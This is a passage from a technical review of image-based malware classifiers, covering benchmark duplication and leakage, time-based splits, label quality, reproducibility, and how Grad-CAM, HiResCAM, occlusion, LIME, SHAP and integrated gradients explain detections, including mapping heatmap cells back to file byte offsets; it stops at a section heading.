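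Malware authors release many slightly different versions of one program. When researchers divide a dataset at random, some versions end up in the training set and others in the test set, and a network can then score well by recognising near-copies of files it has already seen. The usual precaution is to remove files with the same hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, but this removes only exact copies. Two Android apps that differ only in their signing certificate and version number have different hashes, but their DEX code gives the same image.

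In *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, Larson and Leach (2026) searched ten collections for identical or nearly identical images. They compared the images directly and also used a perceptual hash, which gives similar codes to images that look alike. In the official split of MaleVis, a Windows dataset, 50.6% of the test images had such a copy in the training set. In MalNet-Tiny, a subset of MalNet, the share was 36.2%.

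They then trained a ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, twice on seven of the collections, first with the images split at random and then with only one image kept from each group of near-copies.

| Dataset | Platform | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy without near-copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malimg | Windows | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Dumpware10 | Windows, memory contents | 98.0% | 96.7% |
| MaleVis | Windows | 96.4% | 90.3% |
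| AndroDex | Android | 96.3% | 92.7% |
| Virus-MNIST | Windows, first 1,024 bytes | 92.3% | 87.1% |
| MalNet-Tiny | Android | 78.7% | 70.3% |
| MOTIF | Windows | 63.4% | 52.9% |

Five of the seven drops are larger than chance would explain, the exceptions being Malimg and Dumpware10. Removing images also shrinks the training set, which could lower accuracy on its own. Larson and Leach tested this by putting duplicates back into the training set while keeping out copies of the test images. Accuracy stayed within 1.3 points of the lower figure, so most of the loss comes from test images that had a copy in the training set.

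Virus-MNIST had the highest share of exact duplicates, 35.7%, because many programs begin with the same bytes. Like Virus-MNIST, the Kaggle firmware set keeps only the first 1,024 bytes of each file. It was not part of the audit but probably has the same problem, so its 99.38% accuracy may include many files that the network had in effect already seen.

Accuracy also depends on how researchers convert files to images. Larson and Leach trained networks on byteplots of one width and tested them on byteplots of the same programs at another width. Accuracy fell by 20.5 percentage points on Dumpware10 and 33.1 on MOTIF, although the programs' bytes had not changed. Training on several widths at once removed the drop.

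### Families that are easy to tell apart

Accuracy on Malimg barely fell when its near-copies were removed, possibly because the task is easy. Larson and Leach shrank the Malimg images to 32 × 32 pixels and gave them to LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees and is not designed for images. It reached 98.4%, compared with 99.6% for the CNN.

Gibert, Totosis and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Packing on Machine Learning-Based Malware Detection*, recovered 8,263 of the original programs or the security reports on them, and found why classifiers score highly on Malimg. In many families, every file contains the same byte-for-byte identical section, or has section names that no other family uses. These properties alone identify 14 of the 25 families without error. Three more families, all versions of the Lolyda password stealer, are the only ones with a section called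 `.reloc`. An analyst could write rules for these families from a few examples, so a high score on Malimg is weak evidence that a CNN adds anything.

Tests on less convenient collections support this. Beppler, Botacin and colleagues (2019), in *L(a)ying in (Test)Bed*, first repeated published experiments on Malimg and reached about 98%. Nearly all the errors were confusions between similar families, and when they left those families out, several methods reached 100%. They then turned to 19,979 malicious programs that a security response team in Brazil had collected since 2007:

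- With all 5,715 families, the best method was right for 35.1% of the files.
- With the 37 families that had at least 50 files each, the best result was 49.1%, and a CNN reached 45.5%.
- With the ten most common families and 100 files from each, the best result was 78.0%, and the CNN reached 76.5%.
- With the eight most common families, the best result was 88.8%, and the CNN reached 84.8%.

The first result is partly unavoidable, since an average family had only three or four files and a classifier cannot learn a family from so few. The second result is more informative, because 37 families are not many more than Malimg's 25. An accuracy figure means little without the number of families and how researchers chose them.

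### Training on old files and testing on new ones

A deployed detector has to classify malware that appeared after its training. A random split can put files in the training set that are newer than some of the test files, so researchers increasingly train on older files and test on newer ones.

Accuracy can be much lower when the test samples are newer than the training samples. Larson and Leach trained on MOTIF samples from before February 2020 and tested on 299 later ones. Accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 45.4% for random splits with the same number of files per family. Part of this difference comes from near-copies, which made up 2.3% of the later test files but about 18% of the random ones. *Better Call Graphs* (2025) reports a similar fall for Android malware classifiers that use the pattern of calls between a program's functions instead of an image. Their average accuracy fell from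 74.9% to 56.4%.

Simple detection seems to hold up better, at least for a few months. Joyce and colleagues trained LightGBM on ELF files from 52 weeks and tested it on files from the next 12. The area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the detector gives a random malicious file a higher score than a random harmless one, was 0.993. It fell to 0.931 for the 386 malicious ELF files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal had recognised at first, so the share of pairs ranked wrongly rose from 0.7% to about 7%. This is the most relevant result for Linux devices, though the model used byte statistics and text strings rather than images.

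Accuracy figures can still mislead when training and test data are split by time. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) shows that results for Android detectors change with the dates a researcher chooses, an effect the paper calls "temporal luck". A method can look better than a rival because of a favourable training year or a test period in which malware changed little.

### Where the files and labels come from

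Arp and colleagues used two sets of Android apps to measure the effect of taking harmless and malicious files from different sources. Both sets contained the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play. The 1,000 malicious apps came from Chinese app stores in one set and from Google Play in the other.

The Drebin detector's accuracy fell only from 99.4% on the first set to 98.0% on the second, but its recall fell from 96.4% to 84.6%. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the address play.google.com, so the detector had partly learned which store an app came from. Su and colleagues trained their IoT detector on honeypot malware and Ubuntu programs, so it may also have partly learned where a program came from.

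Labels from antivirus products are another source of error, because accuracy then partly measures agreement with those products. Joyce and colleagues rescanned files after at least 30 days, labeled a file malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it and benign if none did, and discarded the rest. This makes the labels more reliable, but it removes from the test the doubtful files that a detector in use must also classify.

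Some labels have little to do with malware families. The labels of Virus-MNIST come from a clustering algorithm that grouped the files by their bytes. Larson and Leach recovered 77% of the labels by running such an algorithm again, so a network that scores well on Virus-MNIST has largely learned to reproduce the algorithm's groupings. In MaleX, a Windows collection of more than a million programs, 17,317 images belong to groups of identical images that include both malware and harmless programs. No network that receives only the image can label all of these correctly. The 19 MalNet classes in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence-Based IoT Device Malware Detection Mechanism Using Image Visualization* include "click", "clicker" and "clicker + + trojan" as separate families, so confusing them counts as an error.

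### Repeating six published experiments

Brosolo and colleagues asked whether other researchers can reproduce the published figures. They rebuilt six CNNs for Windows malware from the descriptions in five papers, and also asked the original researchers for their code. Important details were often missing, such as training settings or the exact split into training, validation and test files, so the team had to deduce them or find them by trial.

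| Network | Dataset | Published accuracy | Repeated accuracy | Accuracy on VX-Zoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Malimg | 98.4% | 98.2% | 94.5% |
| ResNet50 | Malimg | 98.2% | 98.6% | 94.5% |
| IMCFN | Malimg | 97.8% | 98.2% | 94.0% |
| Gibert CNN | Malimg | 94.8% | 99.8% | 95.0% |
| EfficientNetB0 | Big2015 | 99.2% | 98.2% | 96.9% |
| DenseNet121 | Big2015 | 99.7% | 98.5% | 96.6% |

Five of the six networks came within 1.2 points of the published accuracy. Differences in F1 ranged from −0.029, for IMCFN, to +0.004. These gaps are small, but so are the improvements that new papers claim on these benchmarks. The two networks with the highest published scores both lost a point or more. Dividing the files differently alone changed F1 by roughly 0.01 for EfficientNetB0 and DenseNet121.

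The row for the Gibert CNN, a network from 2019, is doubtful. The paper says elsewhere that this network beat an older accuracy of 97.18% by 1.30 points, which would put its published accuracy at about 98.5%. A second table gives its repeated accuracy on Malimg as 97.5% rather than 99.8%. The team changed both the network and the division of the files between the two measurements, which may explain the gap. The definition of accuracy could also contribute. If accuracy is the share of files correctly identified as belonging or not belonging to a family, averaged over the 25 families, a network that mislabels 2.5% of the files scores 99.8%.

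All six networks scored 1.3 to 4.8 points lower on VX-Zoo than the repeated accuracy in the table. Although this collection is newer, testing on it still misses most of the effect of time, because almost all the files in some families come from a single year. All 465 Vtflooder files date from 2015, and 2,984 of the 3,044 Nimul files date from 2021.

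## How does Grad-CAM turn a decision into a heatmap, and how do other methods differ?

Grad-CAM takes the feature maps of one convolutional layer, weights each map by its effect on a class score, and adds the weighted maps together. This produces a small grid of numbers, which software enlarges to the size of the image to make the heatmap. Grad-CAM builds on class activation mapping, an earlier technique that works only for networks whose final layers have a particular structure.

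### Class activation mapping

A feature map keeps the layout of the image, so a high value in its top-left corner means that the filter found its pattern in the top-left part of the image. Fully connected layers blur this information because each of their outputs combines values from every position. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, replaced these layers with global average pooling, which reduces each feature map to the average of its values. A single last layer then multiplies each average by a weight and adds the products to get the class score:

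$$y_c = \sum_k w_k^c \, \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

Here $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of feature map $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ is the number of positions in the map, and $w_k^c$ is the weight of map $k$ for class $c$. The order of the two sums makes no difference, so the same score is also

$$y_c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \Big( \sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij} \Big)$$

The expression in brackets gives one number for each position, and these numbers form the class activation map. Their average is the class score, so the map breaks the score down completely into contributions from each position.

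Class activation mapping (CAM) requires a change to the network. Zhou and colleagues removed the fully connected layers from well-known CNNs and retrained the networks on 1.3 million photographs. The share of photos whose top-scoring class was wrong rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGGnet and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet, though adding two convolutional layers brought AlexNet's down to 44.9%. The resulting maps could locate objects even though the training labels named only the subject of each photo. On a standard localisation test that allows five guesses per photo, the best version had an error rate of 37.1%, compared with 34.2% for an AlexNet trained with the objects' positions.

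### Grad-CAM step by step

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need to alter the network. They replaced the weights of the last layer with gradients, which software can compute for a CNN whatever layers come after the feature maps. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a class $c$ and a convolutional layer.
2. Run the image through the network once. Keep the layer's feature maps $A^k$ and the class score $y_c$, rather than the softmax probability.
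3. Compute the gradient of the score with respect to every value in every feature map, $g^k_{ij} = \partial y_c / \partial A^k_{ij}$.
4. Average the gradients of each feature map to get one weight per map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} g^k_{ij}$$

5. Multiply each map by its weight, add the results, and replace negative values with zero, an operation called ReLU:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k \Big)$$

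6. Scale the grid to values from 0 to 1 and enlarge it to the size of the image. The usual method, bilinear interpolation, fills in the new pixels by blending the nearest grid values.

The whole calculation takes one run of the network and part of a backward pass, the calculation that finds the gradients.

Grad-CAM can produce a heatmap for any class, including one that the network rejected. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (Bhavikatti and Stamp, 2026) computes the heatmap of each Windows program for its true family. If the network misclassified the program, this heatmap explains the score of a family the network did not choose, so an analyst who wants to understand the mistake also needs a heatmap for the predicted family.

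A clear heatmap for a class does not show that the network favoured that class. Selvaraju and colleagues made imperceptible changes to a photo of a dog and a cat that led the network to classify it as an airliner with a probability above 99.99%. The heatmaps for "dog" and "cat" still marked the two animals, which the researchers regard as robustness to manipulation.

Most researchers apply Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer, whose filters respond to the largest and most complex patterns. When Selvaraju and colleagues used earlier layers, which respond to small local details, the heatmaps became progressively worse at locating objects in photographs. The last layer also has the coarsest grid. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, it has 14 × 14 positions in VGG-16 and 7 × 7 in MobileNetV2. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest that the coarse grid is why their maps missed some bicycles, which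 have thin frames. Zhou and colleagues also blamed a 7 × 7 grid for the weak localisation of the original GoogLeNet, and removed layers from it to get a 14 × 14 grid.

The weight $\alpha_k^c$ is an average over all positions in a feature map. It measures how the score would change if every value in the map rose by the same small amount, but not where in the map a rise would matter. Step 5 applies this one weight to every position, so the heatmap can show location accurately only if the network treats all positions in the map alike.

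Grad-CAM's ReLU step removes negative values, which mark places that lowered the class score. Selvaraju and colleagues tested this step by drawing a box around the brightest region of each heatmap and comparing it with the object's true position. Without the ReLU, the error rate rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. A large part of both figures comes from photos that the network misclassified, which count as errors wherever the box is. The test supports using the ReLU to find objects in photographs, but explaining a malware verdict is a different goal. An analyst might also want to know which parts of a file made it look harmless, and the standard heatmap omits them. Reversing the sign of the gradients shows them. Selvaraju and colleagues call the result a counterfactual explanation because it marks the regions whose removal would make the network more confident in the class.

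Each heatmap is scaled so that its strongest position has the value 1, whether that position added 10 points to the score or a tenth of a point. A confident verdict and a doubtful one can therefore produce equally bright spots, and the colours don't show how confident the detector was.

### HiResCAM

Steps 4 and 5 of Grad-CAM separate the gradients from their positions. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, leave out the averaging and multiply each value by its own gradient:

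$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k g^k_{ij} \, A^k_{ij}$$

The remaining steps are the same, including the ReLU and the enlargement.

Draelos and Carin prove that the result is exact if the network has only one fully connected layer after its last convolutional layer and the heatmap comes from that convolutional layer. The gradient at each position is then the weight that the fully connected layer uses there, so HiResCAM repeats the multiplications that produced the class score and stops before adding up the positions. The proof fails for both methods when the network has two or more fully connected layers, as in the small IoT detector by Su and colleagues, which has a layer of 256 units before its output layer.

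Grad-CAM's heatmaps tend to be larger and smoother. Draelos and Carin showed people 250 pairs of heatmaps for the same photos and collected five answers to each of three questions about every pair. For 16 of the 20 types of object, people more often judged the Grad-CAM region bigger. It also overlapped slightly better with the object's true outline in both networks tested, with an average score of 31.8 against 29.1 in one of them.

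Better overlap with the object does not make an explanation more accurate, as Draelos and Carin stress. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, an accurate heatmap marks the water. Likewise, if a malware detector relies on the processor type in the ELF header, the heatmap should mark the header, even if an analyst thinks the header has little to do with malicious behaviour. A heatmap that marked the attack code instead would look more sensible but would be wrong about what the detector used.

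Draelos and Carin also measured how far each method's heatmaps were from the locations the network had used. The distance was zero for HiResCAM on every type of object, and never zero for Grad-CAM. HiResCAM's result follows from the proof, because in these networks the "locations used" are the HiResCAM values themselves. But the comparison also showed that Grad-CAM's error occurs in ordinary photographs, not only in specially constructed cases. The error could be serious in chest scans, where Grad-CAM marked the heart and the body wall for two lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM marked the lungs.

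### A worked example

Suppose the last convolutional layer produces two 2 × 2 feature maps, and the class score has the following gradients with respect to them.

```
map 1     gradients 1     map 2     gradients 2
4  1      1  -1           0  0      0.5  0.5
0  0      0   0           0  2      0.5  0.5
```

Grad-CAM weights map 1 by the average of 1, −1, 0 and 0, which is 0, and map 2 by 0.5. The sum is therefore half of map 2. HiResCAM instead multiplies each map value by the gradient at the same position, which gives 4 × 1 = 4 at the top left, 1 × (−1) = −1 at the top right and 2 × 0.5 = 1 at the bottom right. The ReLU then replaces the −1 with 0.

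```
Grad-CAM     HiResCAM
0  0         4  0
0  1         0  1
```

Grad-CAM marks only the bottom right. HiResCAM marks the top left most strongly.

If a single fully connected layer follows these maps, the gradients are its weights, and the score is 4 − 1 + 1 = 4, ignoring any constant. Setting the 4 at the top left to zero would reduce the score to 0, while setting the 2 at the bottom right to zero would reduce it only to 3. The top left matters most, but the Grad-CAM heatmap leaves it blank. If the image were a byteplot, an analyst using Grad-CAM would start reading near the end of the file, even though the bytes that most affected the score were near the beginning.

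Grad-CAM fails here because the pattern in map 1 raises the score in one place and lowers it in another, so the gradients cancel out. A malware detector could plausibly learn such a rule, since random-looking bytes near the start of a program might suggest packing, while similar bytes near the end might come from a harmless compressed picture. A network can make this distinction if its fully connected layer has a separate weight for each position.

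### Why the pooling layer matters

With global average pooling, every value in a feature map contributes equally to the average, so the gradient is $w_k^c / Z$ at every position. Averaging these identical gradients leaves them unchanged, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same heatmap. This heatmap also matches the class activation map, apart from a constant factor that scaling removes.

Global max pooling keeps only the largest value in each feature map, so the gradient of the score is zero at every other position. Grad-CAM still averages the gradient over all positions and multiplies the entire feature map by that average.

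The next table shows both cases for the feature maps of the worked example. The last layer now gives pooled map 1 a weight of 2 and pooled map 2 a weight of 4. Each heatmap is unscaled and written as top row / bottom row.

| Pooling | Pooled values | Class score | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global average | 1.25 and 0.5 | 4.5 | 2, 0.5 / 0, 2 | 2, 0.5 / 0, 2 |
| Global max | 4 and 2 | 16 | 2, 0.5 / 0, 2 | 8, 0 / 0, 8 |

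Grad-CAM produces the same heatmap in both rows, although the two networks use different positions. In the max-pooling network, the 1 at the top right of map 1 could fall to 0 or rise to 3 without changing the score, but Grad-CAM still gives it some credit. The error grows when a feature map contains several high values. If the four values were 4, 3.9, 3.9 and 3.9, Grad-CAM would mark all four positions almost equally, although the network would use only one.

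Max pooling over small blocks causes the same problem on a smaller scale. In the tiny network from the introduction to CNNs, the feature map had the values 1, 2 and 1 in one column, from top to bottom. The upper 1 was in the same block as the 2, so pooling kept only the 2. Grad-CAM would mark both 1s equally strongly. HiResCAM gives 0 to the upper 1, 2 to the middle value and 0.5 to the lower 1, which adds up to the malicious score of 2.5.

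The choice of pooling also affects what a network learns. Zhou and colleagues trained GoogLeNet with average pooling and with max pooling. The two versions classified photos about equally well, but the class activation maps located objects better with average pooling, with an error rate of 43.0% against 45.3%. The researchers think this is because low values anywhere reduce an average, so training encourages the network to find all the distinctive parts of an object, whereas with max pooling it needs to find only one.

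Many CNNs used for malware images, including ResNet50, DenseNet121 and MobileNetV2, end in global average pooling in their standard form, which affects comparisons between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM. Brosolo and colleagues describe their study as the first to apply HiResCAM to CNNs for malware images. For two of their six networks, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, the two methods should produce identical heatmaps at the last convolutional layer unless the team changed the end of the network.

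Bhavikatti and Stamp also compare the two methods. Their MobileNetV2 has two fully connected layers after global average pooling, so the proof by Draelos and Carin doesn't cover it. The heatmaps should still agree at the layer just before pooling, because the score depends on each feature map only through its average. Any difference would have to come from computing the heatmaps at another layer or from how they are processed.

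### Occlusion, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients

Grad-CAM needs access to a network's internals. Other methods change the input and observe the output, and most of these work with any model. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Malware Analysis*, a survey by Manthena, Shajarian and colleagues (2024), calls them model-agnostic and Grad-CAM model-specific. It also notes that most research on explaining malware detectors concerns Android. The four methods below were developed for general use, and their published computing requirements come from tests on photographs, handwritten digits and text.

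**Occlusion** covers part of the image and measures how much the network's output falls. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of the dog's breed dropped sharply. *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) scores each covered region as $1 - p_M/p$, where $p$ is the original probability and $p_M$ is the probability with the region covered. If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the region scores 0.5.

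Occlusion needs one run of the network for each position of the square, plus one for the original image. A square of 32 × 32 pixels that moves 16 pixels at a time needs 170 runs for an image of 224 × 224 pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues tried six square sizes between 10 and 90 pixels and found that 35 gave the best balance between sharp and smooth maps. They used occlusion to check Grad-CAM on 2,510 photos. The rank correlation between the two methods was 0.254, where 1 means that they put all regions in the same order and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. Class activation mapping reached 0.208 and two other methods 0.168 and 0.220, so Grad-CAM matched occlusion better than they did, but still weakly.

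Two problems make occlusion harder to interpret for malware. The first is the colour of the covering square. Grey is fairly neutral in a photograph, but in a byteplot a grey square is a block of bytes with values around 128, which the network may treat as a pattern. A black square resembles the runs of zeros that are common in program files, so it may be a better choice, although zeros can be informative too. The second problem is repetition. If a file contains the same evidence twice, covering one copy may barely change the output, and neither copy will look important in the heatmap. Deletion and insertion tests, which researchers use to judge heatmaps, cover or restore regions in a similar way.

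**LIME** approximates the model with a much simpler one that is accurate only near the input in question. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide an image into superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels. LIME greys out random combinations of patches and runs the model on each altered image. It then fits a linear model, which gives each patch a weight and adds up the weights of the visible patches. The fit minimises

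$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2$$

where $f(z)$ is the original model's output for altered image $z$, $g(z)$ is the linear model's output, and $\pi(z)$ is larger for images closer to the original. LIME keeps only a limited number of patches, and those with the highest weights form the explanation.

The time needed to explain a verdict depends on the number of altered copies and the speed of the model. With 5,000 copies, explaining one verdict of a random forest of 1,000 decision trees took less than three seconds on a laptop in 2016. Explaining one image prediction by Inception, a large CNN, took about ten minutes. Because the copies are chosen at random, two runs can give different explanations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that fitting the linear model adds uncertainty that users should also take into account.

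LIME can reveal when a detector is right for the wrong reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of the test messages correctly. LIME showed that it relied partly on the word "Posting", which is unrelated to either subject but appeared almost only in the atheism messages. A malware detector makes the same kind of mistake if it relies on where its harmless training files came from.

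**SHAP** treats the parts of an input as players in a game and divides the model's output fairly among them. It uses the Shapley value from game theory, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply to machine-learning models. For part $i$ of an input with $M$ parts, it is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

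where the sum runs over all sets $S$ of other parts, and $f(S)$ is the model's expected output when it knows only the parts in $S$. This is the average change in the output when part $i$ joins the others, over all the orders in which the parts could be added.

One of Lundberg and Lee's examples is a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with either a fever or a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both, adding the fever first raises the score by 5, while adding it after the cough lowers the score from 5 to 2, a drop of 3. The fever's Shapley value is the average of these two changes, which is 1. The cough's value is also 1, and the two values add up to the score of 2. Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values combine three properties: the values add up to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's value never falls if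 the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

The number of sets doubles with each additional part. An image divided into 49 regions, as many as there are positions in MobileNetV2's last feature maps, has about 563 trillion sets. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that exact calculation is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast for every model. Kernel SHAP therefore estimates the values from a sample of the sets. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples for a small image of a handwritten digit. The hybrid detector by Sait and Alkhurayyif would need about 20 hours for that many runs on a Raspberry Pi. Deep SHAP, a version for neural networks, is much faster but relies on approximations. Most versions also assume that the parts of an input are independent, which is clearly false for the neighbouring bytes of a machine instruction.

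**Integrated gradients** is limited to models that have gradients. It addresses a weakness of plain gradients, which can be zero even for an important input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, although the input is the only reason that the output is 1. Their method starts from a baseline, usually a black image, and changes it gradually into the real one. It averages the gradient of each pixel along the way and multiplies this average by the pixel's total change:

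$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, dt$$

Here $x$ is the image, $x'$ the baseline, $F$ the network's output, and $t$ the position between the baseline (0) and the image (1). In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5 and the result is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The values assigned to the pixels always add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the image and for the baseline.

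In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over steps, each requiring a forward and a backward pass through the network. Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 steps sufficient in most cases, but one translation network needed up to 1,000.

Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives no credit to zero bytes in a byteplot, because a zero byte is a black pixel and $x_i - x'_i$ is 0. The method therefore cannot highlight the zeros that fill gaps between the sections of a program, even if a detector recognises a malware family by the length of those gaps. Researchers can choose another baseline, but the heatmap depends on that choice.

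Even exact versions of these methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0 for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, because that input alone sets the output at every step along the path from the baseline. Shapley values split the credit equally, because the output stays at 0 until both inputs are present. Both answers add up to the correct total, and they call the choice between them somewhat subjective. Different heatmaps for the same malware sample therefore don't prove that one method is faulty.

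### Detectors that Grad-CAM cannot explain directly

Grad-CAM needs feature maps that preserve the layout of the input and a score with useful gradients. A random forest has neither. It combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a file is larger than a certain size. A tiny change in the input usually changes no test result, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The same is true of LightGBM, the tree-based program that came close to a CNN on the Malimg images. LIME and Kernel SHAP work for these models, as does Tree SHAP, a version designed for decision trees. *Coalitional strategies for efficient individual prediction explanation* (2021) also lists versions of SHAP for linear models and neural networks, but describes SHAP as very time-consuming overall. A single small decision tree needs no extra method because an analyst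 can read its tests directly.

Grad-CAM does not always suit detectors that classify tables of traffic statistics. It needs feature maps, which random forests and networks made only of fully connected layers do not have. The traffic detector by Liu and colleagues does have them, because it slides filters along a list of 80 numbers, and Grad-CAM's arithmetic also works in one dimension. The heatmap would mark a stretch of that list, but the order of columns in a traffic table is largely a matter of convention, whereas neighbouring pixels in a row of a byteplot are usually neighbouring bytes. A bright stretch might cover a connection's duration and its number of packets merely because those columns are next to each other. SHAP suits such a table better, since it gives each statistic its own value, and 80 statistics are far fewer than the 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 image.

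Some detectors combine several models, and Grad-CAM covers only one of them. The hybrid by Sait and Alkhurayyif runs two networks in parallel, so a heatmap from a layer in one branch leaves out the other branch's contribution. Bhavikatti and Stamp use MobileNetV2 to extract features from images, including images of Grad-CAM heatmaps, and train a random forest on them. Grad-CAM can explain MobileNetV2's own classification but not the forest's. SHAP could rank the features by their effect on the forest's classification, but each feature is a number that a network learned to compute, so the ranking would not show an analyst which part of the program to read.

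## Which bytes of a file does a bright region stand for?

A bright patch in a byteplot's heatmap covers grey texture instead of something a person can recognize, such as a dog's face in a photograph. An analyst therefore has to calculate which file offsets (distances in bytes from the start of the file) the patch stands for.

### From a heatmap cell to file offsets

Suppose a developer draws a 200,000-byte program as a byteplot 256 pixels wide and shrinks the image to 224 × 224 pixels. Grad-CAM then uses a 7 × 7 feature map, the size MobileNetV2 produces, to explain the classification.

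1. The original byteplot has 200,000 / 256 ≈ 781 rows.
2. Seven rows of cells share the height, so each cell is 781 / 7 ≈ 112 rows tall. Seven columns share the width, so each cell is 256 / 7 ≈ 37 bytes wide. The intermediate size of 224 pixels cancels out because the feature map covers the whole image at either size.
3. One cell therefore covers a forty-ninth of the file, or about 4,080 bytes.

These bytes are not consecutive. The cell in the third row and fifth column, for example, covers the following strips (rows and offsets count from 0):

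```
row 223    bytes 57,234 to 57,270
row 224    bytes 57,490 to 57,526
row 225    bytes 57,746 to 57,782
...
row 334    bytes 85,650 to 85,686
```

Each strip starts 256 bytes after the one before, and the 112 strips span about 28,600 bytes, a seventh of the file. The other six cells in the same heatmap row cover the bytes between the strips. A strip of 37 bytes holds about nine MIPS instructions, too few to show what a function does, so in practice an analyst has to read the whole span.

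The finished heatmap looks more precise than this, but nearly all of its 50,176 pixels are interpolated from 49 values. A finer feature map is more precise. In the 14 × 14 map of VGG-16, each cell covers about 1,020 bytes spread over a 14,300-byte stretch of the file.

Coarse cells may explain some disagreements between methods. For AntiFW, a family of Windows malware, *The Road Less Traveled* (2025) reports that class activation mapping marked the leftmost part of the file header, while occlusion and SHAP marked a specific point just after it.

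A cumulative heatmap averages files of different lengths, so it gives only relative positions. The third row of cells covers bytes 57,000 to 86,000 of a 200,000-byte file but bytes 286,000 to 429,000 of a file five times as long. An analyst therefore has to repeat the calculation for each file.

### Left and right depend on the image width

Researchers choose the width of a byteplot in different ways. *Malware Classification Based on Image Segmentation* (2024) compares three rules: a width that depends on the file's size range, the square root of the file size, and a fixed 1,024 pixels. The next table shows the same 200,000-byte file at several widths.

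| Width | Contents of one cell | Heatmap column of byte 60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 112 strips of 37 bytes | Third |
| 447 (square root of the file size) | 64 strips of 64 bytes | Second |
| 512 | 56 strips of 73 bytes | Second |
| 1,024 | 28 strips of 146 bytes | Fifth |

At every width, a cell covers about 4,080 bytes spread over a 28,600-byte stretch of the file, and byte 60,000 stays in the third row of the heatmap but changes column. A highlight's row therefore shows roughly where in the file the bytes are, but its column shows little unless the file has a structure that repeats in step with the width. One example is the symbol table of a 32-bit ELF file, which describes the program's functions and variables. Its entries are 16 bytes long, so they line up in vertical stripes at a width of 256.

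Small insertions also move bytes sideways in the image. If a malware author inserts 100 bytes near the start of a file, every later byte shifts 100 pixels to the right in an image 256 pixels wide, or nearly three columns of the heatmap. Bytes pushed past the right edge continue on the next row.

The width also determines which bytes a filter combines. On a byteplot 256 pixels wide that has not been resized, a 3 × 3 filter combines three groups of three consecutive bytes, with 253 bytes skipped between groups. Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017), in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, point out that this is the same as a one-dimensional filter with gaps.

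### The receptive field

A cell also responds to pixels outside the area it lies over. The receptive field of a value in a feature map is the part of the image that can affect it. In the small IoT detector by Su and colleagues, a filter in the first layer reads 3 × 3 pixels. Pooling combines 2 × 2 neighbouring results, which together depend on 4 × 4 pixels. A filter in the second layer then combines 3 × 3 pooled values spaced two pixels apart, so its result depends on 4 + 2 × 2 = 8 pixels in each direction. Neighbouring values in that layer are also two pixels apart, so each one lies over a 2 × 2 patch but has a receptive field of 8 × 8 pixels.

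In ResNet50, the same calculation gives more than 400 pixels for the last layer, so a cell can respond to almost any part of a 224-pixel image. Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, used photographs to test which pixels a cell depends on in practice. They changed an image in small steps to push one cell's values towards zero, and treated the pixels that changed most as the ones it depends on. In ResNet101, some cells depended on a small area, such as a bear's ear, and others on much of the animal and its surroundings. Among the face-recognition networks they compared, cells in the shallowest depended on pixels near their own position, while in two deeper networks, cells at the top of the map depended on the centre of the face.

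Zhang and Günther show this on a few example images, none of them malware. If it also holds for byteplots, a bright cell at the top of the heatmap does not prove that a deep network used the file header, because the evidence could be much further down. Moving down one pixel in the resized image skips about 900 bytes of the 200,000-byte file, so a receptive field that extends 32 pixels below its cell covers another 28,600 bytes.

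### What resizing does to the bytes

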